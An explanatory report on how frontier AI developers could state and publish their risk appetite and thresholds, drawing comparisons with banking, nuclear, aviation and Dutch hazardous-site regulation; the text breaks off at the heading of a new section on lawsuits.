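# Corporate disclosure of risk appetite for AI, and whether publishing risk assessments changes what firms do

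## What is a risk appetite, and how does it differ from a risk assessment?

A risk appetite is the amount and type of risk that an organisation is willing to take in pursuit of its aims. Suppose that two firms each want to open a chemical plant, and that engineers at both estimate a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an accident that kills someone living nearby. Firm A opens its plant because it accepts a risk of up to 1 in 1,000 a year, while Firm B stops work because its limit is 1 in 100,000. Further engineering study would not resolve this difference, because the firms already agree on the risk assessment and differ only in their risk appetite.

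People in the town beside Firm A's plant could read the whole engineering study and still not know that limit. The companies that build the most advanced AI systems have put the public in much the same position. They publish long documents about what their models might do or help someone do, but they rarely state how much danger they are willing to impose on others. Should they state it, and does publishing any of this change what a company does? The answers depend on a few terms that people often confuse.

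### Risk and its assessment

"Risk" has two standard meanings. *Risk management* (2018), the International Organization for Standardization's guideline ISO 31000, defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The effect can be good or bad, so a product that might sell unexpectedly well carries risk. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) contrast this with ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for safety standards, which defines risk as the probability of harm to people combined with the severity of that harm. They give priority to the safety meaning for AI, and this report uses it from here on. Under that definition, a 1 in 10,000 chance of a thousand deaths is a greater risk than the same chance of one death.

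In ISO 31000, a risk assessment has three steps: identification, analysis and evaluation. The organisation first finds and describes what might happen, then works out how likely it is and how bad it would be. Finally, it compares the result with criteria it chose at the outset to decide whether it needs to do anything more.

Risk appetite enters at evaluation, the last step of a risk assessment and an easy one to overlook. Engineers can identify and analyse risks using data, models and expert judgement, but evaluation also requires a decision about how much risk is too much, which data cannot supply. A company can therefore publish a document it calls a risk assessment, with careful estimates, and leave out the criterion for judging them. Readers can then check the estimates but cannot compare them with the criterion themselves.

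After evaluating a risk, a firm can change it, for example by dropping the activity, adding safeguards or buying insurance. ISO calls this step treatment, and whatever risk remains is the residual risk. Suppose Firm B builds a second containment wall and its engineers' estimate falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 200,000 a year. The residual risk is now below the firm's limit, so it opens the plant after all. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022), a national edition of ISO's risk vocabulary with identical wording, notes that residual risk can include risks that nobody has identified. The estimate of 1 in 200,000 covers only the accidents that the engineers thought of.

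### Appetite, threshold and capacity

The companion vocabulary to ISO 31000, reprinted by the Bureau of Indian Standards, defines risk appetite as the amount and type of risk that an organisation is willing to "pursue or retain". ISO 31000 itself does not define the term, but it advises organisations to specify how much risk they may take, and of what type, and to make sure their stakeholders hear about it. Stakeholders include anyone a decision can affect, even people outside the organisation. The standard is guidance, so firms do not have to follow it.

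A risk threshold is narrower than a risk appetite. It is a stated level of likelihood and severity above which the organisation does not accept the risk, and it is the part of an appetite that other people can compare with a risk estimate. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, explain that a threshold can be a number, a range such as 1–5%, or a phrase such as "only proceed if risk is deemed low". Regulators of nuclear power and aviation use numbers. An appetite can also cover matters that no single threshold can express, such as which kinds of risk a firm welcomes, which it avoids and why.

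Risk capacity is the most risk an organisation could take on without losing something essential, such as its solvency or its ability to meet its legal obligations. Capacity is, at least in principle, a matter of fact. Organisations choose their risk appetite, and sensible ones keep it within their capacity.

Sources use these terms differently. Koessler and colleagues list "risk limits", "tolerability limits" and "risk tolerances" as other names for thresholds. In the ISO vocabulary, however, "risk tolerance" means the readiness of an organisation or an affected outsider to bear residual risk. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the level of risk that society is willing to accept from AI. Koessler and colleagues point out that the "risk thresholds" in OpenAI's 2023 safety policy described only what a model could do and contained no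 likelihoods. Below, "appetite" means the willingness to take risk and "threshold" means the stated line, whatever terms a source uses.

### How banks use a risk appetite

Risk appetite is most fully developed as an idea in banking. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation, published *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* in 2013 as part of an effort to reduce moral hazard at the largest institutions. Moral hazard arises here because a bank that expects a government rescue has reason to take more risk than it would if its owners had to bear the whole loss.

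In an invented example, a bank holds $12 billion of capital and its regulator requires it to keep $8 billion. Its risk capacity is roughly $4 billion, the most it could lose without breaking that rule. The board decides that the bank should lose no more than $1.5 billion in a very bad year. It approves a written risk appetite statement that includes this figure and also covers risks that are harder to measure, such as misconduct and money laundering. The chief executive, the chief risk officer and the chief financial officer then divide the $1.5 billion into limits of $800 million for lending, $500 million for trading and $200 million for everything else. If the trading desk takes positions that could lose $600 million in such a year, it has breached its limit, even though the bank as a whole may still be within the $1.5 billion.

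Under the principles, the head of a business line promptly reports a breach to the chief risk officer and senior management. If the breach is serious enough to threaten the bank's overall risk appetite, the chief risk officer takes it to the board and the chief executive. The chief executive must have a policy for telling the board and the supervisor (the public authority that oversees the bank) about serious breaches. Internal auditors check whether staff identify and report breaches. The Financial Stability Board also suggests that supervisors read board minutes to check that directors did not merely "rubber stamp" what management gave them.

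Publication plays a small part. Under the principles, banks should share non-confidential information with outsiders such as shareholders, depositors and bond investors. But the risk appetite statement is mainly a tool for the board to direct the bank, with oversight from a supervisor.

A bank's risk appetite also mostly concerns its own losses. The principles do tell boards to consider customers' interests, and the worry about moral hazard is about losses that fall on the public. But the suggested measures are the bank's own earnings, capital and liquidity. Catastrophic harm from AI would fall largely on people who own no part of the company and may never have used its products. Koessler and colleagues separate risks to society from risks to the business for this reason, and they treat "risk appetite" as a term for business risk. Applying it to an AI company's willingness to endanger other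 people extends the term beyond its usual meaning.

Banks base their risk appetite on their capacity to absorb losses, because their capital limits to some extent how much their owners can sensibly gamble. Capacity is of little use for AI, because a company's balance sheet has no bearing on how many strangers its product could hurt. The parts of the banking framework that carry over are procedural: a board-approved statement, limits that follow from it, and a duty to report breaches.

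### The terms used for AI

Frontier AI means highly capable general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence. Since 2023, some frontier developers have published safety frameworks, policies for assessing and managing severe risks from their most capable models. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, counted thirteen organisations with one by October 2025. The names differ (Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework), but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most focus on the same few dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and AI systems that act autonomously in dangerous ways.

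These are the usual candidates for catastrophic risk, the risk of the most severe harms. The term has no single definition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples. By design, it does not use the definitions in statutes such as California's SB 53, which sets specific thresholds.

Most safety frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger extra safeguards. One of Anthropic's is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. This threshold does not specify a probability of harm. The danger such a model adds also depends on how many people want these weapons, how competent they are and how well society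 has prepared. Koessler and colleagues therefore call capability an imperfect proxy for risk, but they recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now because risk estimates are still so unreliable.

A capability threshold still depends on a risk appetite. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes thresholds as a way for developers to keep risks "within acceptable levels", so someone must have decided what is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) likewise treats each of one company's capability thresholds as an implicit risk tolerance and calls for an explicit one, ideally with a probability and a severity for each type of risk.

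Absolute and marginal risk are harder to tell apart. Absolute risk is all the risk that a company's systems pose, while marginal risk is what they add to the risk that other developers' systems already pose. Suppose a new model would give criminals a 1% chance per year of carrying out a disastrous attack if it were the only model in the world. Its absolute risk is 1%. But suppose rival models already give criminals a 1% chance, and the new one would raise the total only to 1.1%, because criminals who can use one model gain little from a second. Its marginal risk is then 0.1 percentage points.

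Both figures are correct, but a company that reports only the marginal one will look much safer. If ten companies in turn each add 0.1 percentage points, the total risk rises from 1% to 2%, though none of them has exceeded a limit of 0.1 points. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" effect. They also use "marginal" more broadly, for the difference from any baseline, such as human performance, the company's own previous model or the technology of 2023. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* adds that developers are inconsistent in specifying their baseline. Under the Financial Stability Board's principles, banks should not set their limits strictly by comparison with their peers, which would be the most convenient baseline.

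A system card is published with a model and describes the model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic also publishes periodic Risk Reports that cover its models together. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that these reports go beyond system cards by covering overall and marginal risk and the company's reasons for going ahead. In an external review, an outside body examines a company's risk assessment with access to material the public does not see.

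### Four things a company can publish

An AI company can disclose four different things about risk. The examples below are invented and all concern one model.

| What the company discloses | Example |
|---|---|
| What could go wrong | The model might help a small group to make a biological weapon. |
| How likely it is, and how bad | With current safeguards, the chance of an attack that kills more than 1,000 people is 1 in 5,000 a year. |
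| How much risk it accepts | The company will not release a model for which that chance is above 1 in 10,000 a year. |
| What it did as a result | The company delayed the release by three months, added safeguards, and went ahead when the estimate had fallen to 1 in 20,000. |

A company can publish a risk estimate, a risk threshold or a list of new safeguards without publishing the other two. If it gives an estimate of 1 in 5,000 but no threshold, readers have to decide for themselves whether that risk is acceptable. If it gives a threshold but no estimate, nobody can check whether it is keeping to that threshold. A company that reports only its new safeguards shows that it did something, but not that it did enough.

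A company's conduct reveals only part of its risk appetite, so there is still reason to state it. Koessler and colleagues observe that any company deploying a frontier model necessarily accepts some risk, such as a 0.01% increase in the chance that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon. Campos and colleagues agree that developers set a tolerance implicitly through their choice of safeguards, but add that most outsiders have no way to tell what it is. Even when a company publishes its risk estimate, releasing a model at an estimated 1 in 5,000 shows that it will accept that much risk, but not whether it would also have gone ahead at 1 in 500.

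## How do other industries decide how much risk is acceptable?

In several dangerous industries, a public authority has stated the acceptable level of risk as a number. The table gives four examples, and its British and aviation figures are those reported by Koessler and colleagues. The units differ, so a smaller number does not necessarily mean a stricter rule.

| Industry | Limit or goal | What the number measures | Who set it |
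|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear power | About 1 in 2 million for sudden death and 1 in 500,000 for fatal cancer | Yearly risk to an average person living near a plant | Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), 1986 |
| UK nuclear power | "Unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000, "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million | Yearly risk of death to a member of the public from one plant | The nuclear regulator, using a scheme from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) |
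| US aviation | 1 in a billion | Chance per flight-hour of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing | Federal Aviation Administration |
| Dutch hazardous sites | 1 in 100,000 for ten or more deaths, and far less for larger accidents | Yearly chance of such an accident at one site | Dutch government |

### Risk to one person and risk to many

Individual risk is the chance that a given person dies, usually a hypothetical person living near the site. Societal risk is the chance that a single accident kills many people. An explosives warehouse that gives each neighbour a 1 in a million chance of death per year has the same individual risk whether it has ten neighbours or ten thousand, so a regulator who looked only at individual risk would approve it in either case.

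Dutch policy on hazardous sites limited individual risk at nearby homes to 1 in a million a year. It also set a curve for societal risk, on which the permitted frequency of accidents falls with the square of the number of deaths. In its usual form, the curve allows accidents with N or more deaths to occur with a frequency of up to 0.001/N² per year.

| Deaths in one accident | Permitted frequency per year | Frequency multiplied by deaths |
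|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million | 0.00001 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 0.000001 |

An accident ten times as deadly has to be a hundred times as rare. If the government had cared only about the average number of deaths per year, ten times as rare would have been enough. Squaring the factor reflects an extra aversion to disasters, which is a political choice.

Suppose a chemical site has two possible accidents. One would kill 10 people and has a yearly chance of 1 in 200,000, while the other would kill 100 and has a yearly chance of 1 in 5 million. The site passes at 10 deaths, because the combined chance of the two accidents is about half of what the curve permits. It fails at 100 deaths, where the chance is twice the permitted figure, even though the larger accident would cause fewer deaths per year on average. The curve was a guide, so a local authority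 could still approve such a site, but it had to justify the decision.

The American goals contain no such curve. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a 2025 history, the commission's expert advisory committee proposed limits on societal risk in 1980. The committee suggested a maximum of ten cancer deaths for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours of nuclear electricity. Pollution from a coal plant with the same output was estimated to cause 10 to 200 deaths. The final policy has no numerical limit on societal risk, only a statement that it should be comparable to or less than the risk from competing ways of generating electricity. The policy's two numerical goals are for the risk to an average individual near the plant, so neither depends on how many people an accident could kill.

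This difference matters a great deal for catastrophic risk. If an AI system created a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of an attack that killed 8 million people, about one in every thousand alive, the average person's risk of dying in it would be 1 in a million a year. That is right at the British line for "broadly acceptable" risk, but few people would accept a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of such a disaster.

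### Where the numbers come from

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required "adequate protection" of the public without defining it. For two decades regulators relied on cautious design and several layers of safeguards, but they had no method for estimating the remaining risk until the Reactor Safety Study provided one in 1975. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission urged the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to explain its safety objectives more clearly. The NRC held workshops, took public comments, tried out a draft policy for two years and adopted final safety goals in 1986.

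The NRC started from the principle that nuclear power should add "no significant additional risk" to anyone's life or health. It set a goal that reactor accidents add no more than 0.1% to the accident risk people already face. If accidents of every other kind give an average American a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying each year, the goal for reactor accidents is at most 1 in 2 million. Many industry commenters thought 1% was more appropriate. The NRC defended 0.1% as low enough that people near a plant would have no special concern about it, but acknowledged that a higher risk would not necessarily be significant.

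The goals also cover only harm to health. NRC staff noted in 1997 that Chernobyl had shown how serious land contamination could be. The commission considered widening the policy then and again after the Fukushima accident in 2011, but has left the text unchanged since 1986.

The HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, also began with risks people already faced. Workers in the most dangerous trades had roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying on the job each year, and the HSE treated this as the most any worker should face. It set the limit for members of the public at 1 in 10,000 because others impose the risk on them.

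Aviation officials used accident records to decide how much risk to accept. Large aircraft had averaged about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. The officials assumed that a new design might have around 100 failures that could each bring it down. They divided the allowed rate of one accident per 10 million hours equally among these failures, which left one per billion hours for each.

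### How companies show that they comply

Severe reactor accidents are too rare for engineers to estimate their frequency by counting them, so they use probabilistic risk assessment. They list the events that could start an accident and multiply the frequency of each by the chance that every safeguard against it fails. For example, if a plant lost outside power once every 20 years, its backup generators all failed 1 time in 1,000, and its operators then failed to restore power soon enough 1 time in 10, the estimated frequency of reactor core damage from this cause would be 1/20 × 1/1,000 × 1/10, or 1 in 200,000 a year.

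The engineers add up all such sequences to get the plant's total frequency of core damage. They then estimate how often the containment building would also fail, where the radiation would go and how many people it would kill. Each step adds uncertainty, so the NRC mostly relies on benchmarks for the earlier steps. These include frequencies, per reactor per year, of less than 1 in 10,000 for core damage and less than 1 in 100,000 for a large release of radiation that begins before people nearby can evacuate. Because the benchmarks apply to each reactor separately, a fleet of 100 reactors that only just met the core damage benchmark would average one core damage accident per century.

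Such substitutes can fail to match the goals they stand in for. The NRC had earlier proposed that a "large release" of any kind should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. Its staff spent several years trying to define the term but gave up in 1993, after finding that any definition would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals.

The commission uses the 1986 goals to judge whether its regulations are strict enough in general, and companies comply by following the regulations. To get a licence, a company does not need to prove that its reactor meets the goals, because the commission decided in 1990 that risk estimates were still too uncertain to serve as licensing standards. Koessler and colleagues describe this indirect use of risk thresholds as uncommon. In most industries that have thresholds, companies compare their risk estimates directly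 with the thresholds before making a major decision.

To certify an aircraft, the manufacturer breaks each catastrophic failure down into the smaller faults that could cause it, then shows the regulator that their combined probability is low enough. If three hydraulic systems each fail once in 1,000 hours, all three would fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours, provided the failures are independent. If debris from a burst engine can cut all three lines at once, the true probability could be far higher.

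### Reducing risk below the limit

In Britain, an operator also has to make risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Above the HSE's upper line, the activity must normally change or stop, whatever its benefits. Below the lower line, regulators do not usually ask for further reductions. Between the two, the operator must keep adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth. This test comes from a 1949 court case about a coal mine.

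Suppose a plant gives each of its 1,000 neighbours a 1 in 50,000 chance of death per year, which falls between the lines. A new safety system would halve the risk, preventing 0.3 deaths on average over 30 years. If the regulator values preventing one death at £2 million, the system is worth £600,000. The operator would probably have to install it even if it cost £1 million, because that is not grossly out of proportion to the benefit, but could refuse if it cost £50 million.

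The American equivalent for radiation is "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA. It requires nuclear plants, hospitals and universities to keep doses as far below fixed limits as is practical. Those limits are 5,000 millirem a year for a radiation worker and 100 millirem, or about ten chest X-rays, for a member of the public (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*).

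In July 2026 the NRC proposed to abolish ALARA and keep the dose limits, with stricter protective measures as a worker's dose approaches the maximum. It was still preparing the change in late August, according to *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026). Critics of ALARA say a company cannot easily tell when it has done enough. Extra protection can also do harm, because a worker in a full suit and respirator moves more slowly and may suffer more from heat than from a low dose of radiation. The NRC expects doses to stay far below the limits without ALARA, partly because work in high-radiation areas is slow and expensive. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, responds that ALARA already allows trade-offs against cost, and that the NRC should improve it instead of abolishing it.

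The limit on workers' radiation doses gives some reason to agree with Lyman. The International Commission on Radiological Protection recommends an average of no more than 2,000 millirem a year, less than half the American maximum. McDermott reports that the NRC earlier decided against adopting that figure, partly because workers were already receiving less. If ALARA helped to keep their doses down, removing it would weaken the case for leaving the limit so high. Similarly, an AI company that published a risk threshold with no duty to reduce risk further could stop improving its safeguards as soon as its estimated risk fell below the threshold.

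### Who decides, and with what evidence

Public authorities set all four of these standards, whereas a bank's board chooses its own risk appetite. Nuclear industry groups did submit proposals for the American safety goals, and the industry later adopted a core damage target of 1 in 100,000 a year for new designs, ten times stricter than the official benchmark. The NRC welcomed the target but declined to require it.

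The NRC's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026) gave American reactor developers more say in how much risk is acceptable. It created an optional licensing route, in force since 29 April 2026, under which an applicant can propose its own measure of overall risk and its own target, and the NRC decides whether to accept them. One member of the public had asked the commission to write the 1986 health goals into the rule, and another wanted a number for acceptable risk. The NRC (2026) replied to such comments that the 1986 goals are one acceptable approach among others and that no single requirement determines whether a plant is "safe enough".

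These industries also have evidence for their calculations. Power cuts, generator faults and hydraulic leaks happen often enough for engineers to measure their frequency. Engineers understand reactors and aircraft well enough to combine those frequencies and estimate the likelihood of accidents that have rarely or never happened.

Risk estimates for nuclear plants can be poor. The Union of Concerned Scientists compared two plants in Tennessee, Sequoyah and Watts Bar, which share a design and an owner. An accident at Watts Bar was originally calculated to be about 13 times as likely as one at Sequoyah, but only twice as likely after some recalculation. The group also found that a backup shutdown system in plants designed by General Electric had been much less reliable in practice than estimated in the risk assessments.

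AI developers have no long record of component failures to combine into an overall estimate of risk, and no established engineering method for calculating the probability of a disaster from a model's test results. Much of the danger would also come from deliberate misuse, and the risk of deliberate acts is hard to quantify even in the nuclear industry. When the NRC issued its draft goals in 1983, it left out sabotage and the diversion of nuclear material because it had no basis for measuring those risks. It said it would do everything necessary to keep them very low, but it did not set a numerical limit.

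## Why ask AI companies to publish the risk they accept?

Regulators set the risk limits for nuclear reactors and aircraft, but AI companies mostly choose their own. Any company that releases a frontier model accepts some risk, whether or not it has written down how much.

Much of that risk falls on people who never agreed to it. Someone who buys a cheaper, less safe car has at least made a choice and saved some money, but someone who dies in an epidemic that a chatbot helped start may never have heard of the chatbot's maker, and had no chance to refuse the risk or ask for payment. People in that position have a reasonable claim to know how much danger a company has decided to expose them to.

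A capability threshold does not show how much risk a company accepts. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, an essay from SaferAI, the organisation behind the framework by Campos and colleagues, describes an argument its staff have often encountered. Two people disagree about whether a company's planned safeguards are enough for a dangerous model. One fears an attack that kills more than a million people. The other puts the chance at about 5% and, when pressed, calls that acceptable because they think holding back would be at least as risky. No further test of the model could settle whether a 5% chance of a million deaths is worth taking, although until then the two had seemed to be arguing about technology.

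If a company publishes only its capability thresholds and safeguards, readers know what triggers the safeguards but not how much risk the company expects to remain once they are in place. A critic then cannot tell whether to dispute the company's estimate or its values. The critic could ask for the evidence behind an estimated remaining risk of 0.001%, but most people would object to a company accepting a 5% risk, however good its evidence was.

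This argument shows that someone outside the company should know how much risk it accepts. It is less clear that the public should know, because a regulator with the power to stop a release could assess the figure in confidence. The case for publication is strongest where no regulator has that power.

### Turning an accepted risk into rules for engineers

Koessler and colleagues want companies to state risk thresholds but not to rely on them directly. For example, a company would first decide that its system must not raise the likelihood of a given amount of economic damage from cybercrime by more than a set number of percentage points. It would then use that limit to help set its capability thresholds, and use the capability thresholds to make most day-to-day decisions.

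Campos and colleagues describe a method for turning a company's risk tolerance into measurable thresholds. The company first sets its tolerance, ideally as a probability multiplied by a severity. Where severity is hard to quantify, it can instead put a probability on a described scenario, such as "no more than 10% chance per year" that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The company then breaks the scenario into steps, asks experts to estimate each one, and uses the estimates to derive pairs of thresholds. Each pair has one threshold for a "key risk indicator", such as a score on a set of hacking tasks, and one for a "key control indicator", which measures how well the safeguards work. Whenever a model reaches the risk threshold, the safeguards must meet the matching control threshold.

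Suppose that a company will accept a 1% chance per year that criminals use its model to shut down a power grid. Its experts think that ten groups will try each year, and that a model that completes 60% of the hacking tasks would give each group a 1% chance of success if there were no safeguards. The yearly risk would then be about 10 × 1%, or 10%, so the safeguards must stop nine groups in ten. A model that completes 80% of the tasks would give each group a 4% chance, so the safeguards must stop 39 groups in 40. The last column of the table shows how the targets change if the company accepts only a tenth as much risk.

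| Model's score on the hacking tasks | Each group's chance of success without safeguards | Share of groups to stop, if the limit is 1% a year | Share to stop, if the limit is 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1% | 90% | 99% |
| 80% | 4% | 97.5% | 99.75% |

Any two of the tolerance, the capability threshold and the safeguard target therefore determine the third. A company that publishes a capability threshold of 60% and promises "strong safeguards" could be in either of the last two columns. Under the method, a company that cannot reach the required safeguard target must pause development until it can. Campos and colleagues add that few safeguards exist for the most serious risks, so a company would often have to limit the model's capabilities instead.

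The weak point is the link between the test score and the real world. The example depends entirely on the experts' belief that a score of 60% means a 1% chance of success. Campos and colleagues suggest a Delphi survey, in which experts give estimates over several rounds and revise them after seeing the group's answers. The experts would judge, for instance, which task a model must complete to raise a criminal gang's chance of getting malware into a large American company by 10 percentage points. The result would still be a judgement, but an explicit one that others could challenge.

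By 2026 companies had largely adopted the last step that Koessler and colleagues recommend, but not the first. Research on the kind of modelling that SaferAI proposes has grown, with SaferAI choosing cyberattacks as its first test case, but Ziosi and colleagues list tying criteria for acceptable risk to actual harm as an open problem. Governments have not supplied the missing numbers either. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of researchers at GovAI, the OECD and Oxford, found that it was still unclear which thresholds would be appropriate.

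### Asking for the whole risk

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has long warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer of MIRI reviewed the frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published by March 2025. None stated how much residual risk the company would accept or described a process for estimating it. The paper asks each company to publish the total risk it expects to impose, how reliable its safeguards are, how often its tests will miss a danger or raise a false alarm, and how much residual risk it accepts. It also asks each company to explain how it arrived at each figure, and either to stop or to say why going ahead is worth the risk.

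They ask for the total risk because a list of known dangers can leave out most of it. Suppose a company has reduced the combined risk from the dangers on its list to 0.1%, but there is a 10% chance that its model has a dangerous ability the tests missed, and a 5% chance that such an ability, with no safeguards against it, would lead to catastrophe. That adds 0.5%, five times the risk from the listed dangers. The company could meet all its capability thresholds without mentioning the larger figure.

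Collman and colleagues expect that a realistic risk estimate would show that further development is reckless and scare off investors, and they think companies avoid making one partly for that reason. Readers who are less pessimistic about AI can still accept the demand for disclosure, since a company that believes its risk is tiny should find it easier to publish its estimate. Anthropic's Risk Reports are probably the closest thing in 2026 to what the three writers wanted.

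Collman and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's 2023 framework, which allowed the company to keep developing models that it rated as "high" risk after safeguards. They thought this was far too much risk, but they preferred even a vague statement to silence. They could object to the level because OpenAI had disclosed it.

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to set out the thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) proposed thresholds instead of waiting for companies to do so. Its recommendations cover weapons and cyberattacks, as well as harms that most safety frameworks omit, such as discrimination and economic disruption. It advises companies to aim for good thresholds instead of perfect ones while data are scarce.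 In 2026 the recommendations were still one proposal among several, and Ziosi and colleagues describe no consensus around them.

### What happens when each company chooses separately

Suppose five developers each accept a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and these chances are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is then 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. Over ten years it is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, even though every developer could truthfully report that it had kept to its limit each year.

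To hold their combined risk to 1% a year, the five developers would each have to stay below about 0.2%, and a sixth developer would lower that limit further. A bank's board sets one total and divides it among the lending and trading desks, but AI developers have no common board to do this. Campos and colleagues mean society's tolerance, which suggests that someone should set the total before anyone divides it. Until that happens, published limits would at least let outsiders see what the combined risk might be.

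The combined risk in a single year depends on whether the developers fail independently, though less than one might expect. If each of five developers has a 1% risk, the combined risk is between 1% and 5%. It is 1% if they only fail together, perhaps because they share a faulty safety technique, and 5% if no two fail in the same year.

The ten-year figure depends much more on the assumption that the risks are independent. Suppose that all five developers rely on the same safety technique, which has a 10% chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, each developer has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe every year. If it is sound, the risk is zero. Each developer's risk in the first year is still 1%, but the combined risk over ten years is about 10% instead of 39%, because there is a 90% chance that the technique is sound and no developer causes a catastrophe.

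Assuming that companies' risks are independent also ignores how developers affect one another. A company that sees a rival accept a 1% risk might cut its own testing to keep up, which would raise its own risk above 1%. Outsiders therefore need to know what each company thinks could cause the catastrophe, as well as how likely it thinks that is.

### Are the estimates good enough?

A company can choose a limit on the risk it accepts even if nobody can estimate that risk reliably. In the same way, a town can decide to accept no more than a 1 in a million chance of a chemical disaster before any engineer has looked at the plant. Koessler and colleagues largely accept that estimates of AI risk are unreliable, and they would give risk thresholds a more direct role only if the estimates improve. Poor estimates make it hard to check whether a company is keeping to its limit, which removes much,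 but not all, of the value of stating one.

SaferAI's essay compares AI to nuclear power, where early risk estimates were also poor. According to the essay, producing those estimates pushed experts to publish their methods, which led to outside criticism and gradual improvement. The precedent is encouraging but only partly applies, because AI developers lack the failure records that nuclear engineers could use to check their models.

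A related worry is false precision, since a published figure of 0.7% looks like a measurement even when it is a guess. SaferAI suspects that some developers already make such estimates privately but don't publish them because numbers seem unserious. Collman and colleagues reply that a company that understands a danger poorly should show this by giving a wide range. They also expect critics to attack whatever figures companies publish, and consider that criticism a large part of the reason to publish them.

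A range of risk estimates helps only if the company explains how it will use the range. Suppose the company's limit is 1% and its experts' estimates run from 0.1% to 5%, with a median of 0.7%. It could go ahead because the median is below the limit, or stop because the highest estimate is above it. A published rule for such cases would reveal more about the company's risk appetite than a more precise estimate would.

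Some harms cannot be expressed as the probability of an event. Suppose AI systems from several companies replace a third of customer service workers over five years, while prices fall and some of the workers find better jobs. There is no single event whose probability anyone could limit to 1%, and people would disagree about whether the result was harmful overall. Each company could also correctly say that the jobs would have disappeared even if it had not sold AI systems.

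Concentration of power is harder still, because it can build up through many steps that are each legal and popular, and the company that sets the limit may be the one that gains the power. Ziosi and colleagues note that tests of a model's performance are poorly suited to risks of this kind, such as those to fundamental rights. They cite an attempt by Raman and colleagues to set thresholds for social harms, as well as other researchers who doubt that such harms can be expressed in the terms of risk management.

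A risk appetite can be expressed partly in words, so a company could still publish what it will not do, such as help anyone evade an election result, and which social changes would make it reconsider a product. If it published only a number for catastrophic risk, its disclosure might look complete when it was not. Collman and colleagues found a similar gap in Anthropic's 2025 policy, which left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because the company did not yet understand the danger well enough. They argue that evidence that a risk is below a stated level would justify leaving it out, but poor understanding of the risk does not.

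### Who should choose the limit, and who should do the estimating?

Companies lack the authority to decide how much danger the public should bear. Koessler et al. and Campos et al. accept this and would prefer regulators to set the limits. But they argue that companies are already making this choice, and that a published choice is easier to challenge than a hidden one. Campos et al. also want companies to consult the public and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries. Ziosi et al. mention proposals for panels drawn from different parts of society.

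One risk is that a company's number would become the standard simply because it came first. A regulator starting from an industry limit of 1% might consider 0.5% strict, although aviation and nuclear regulators use far lower figures for much smaller accidents. On the other hand, SaferAI's essay argues that because AI changes so fast, regulators would find it much easier to set a risk tolerance than to choose capability thresholds and safeguards. Companies that had already worked with explicit limits could show regulators how to set one.

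The choice also depends on what the public gets in return. The person who accepted a 5% chance of a million deaths was comparing it with the risk of inaction. A company might make the same comparison and count cures for diseases, or its own survival, among the benefits. Collman and colleagues therefore want companies that use benefits to justify risks to publish estimates of those benefits too. Ziosi and colleagues warn that cost-benefit analysis works poorly when uncertainty is high and when nobody can quantify the harms. Even a perfect analysis would not settle whether the people who bear the risk are the ones who benefit.

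A low limit also gives a company a reason to produce low estimates. Suppose it has promised to stay below 0.1% a year, and its staff estimate a 10% chance that a hostile group tries to misuse the model, a 30% chance that the group gets past the safeguards and a 10% chance that its attack then works. Multiplied together, these give 0.3%, so the company has to delay the release. Without lying, the staff could decide that 7%, 20% and 7% are just as plausible, since each change is small enough to defend. The result would then be 0.098%, and the company could go ahead.

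Companies already have an incentive to underestimate their risks. SaferAI expects developers in a race to do so even when they publish no numbers, and without numbers outsiders can't see it happening. A strict limit adds to the pressure, because exceeding it would stop a release as well as look bad. Campos and colleagues recommend that a company set its tolerance and do most of its risk modelling before it trains the model, when less money depends on the answer, and that it have an independent audit function. External review would help more, provided that the reviewers could see and dispute each input. Without such checks, a company with a limit of 1% and honest estimates could be safer than one that has a limit of 0.1% but underestimates its risk.

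### Would a written limit invite lawsuits?

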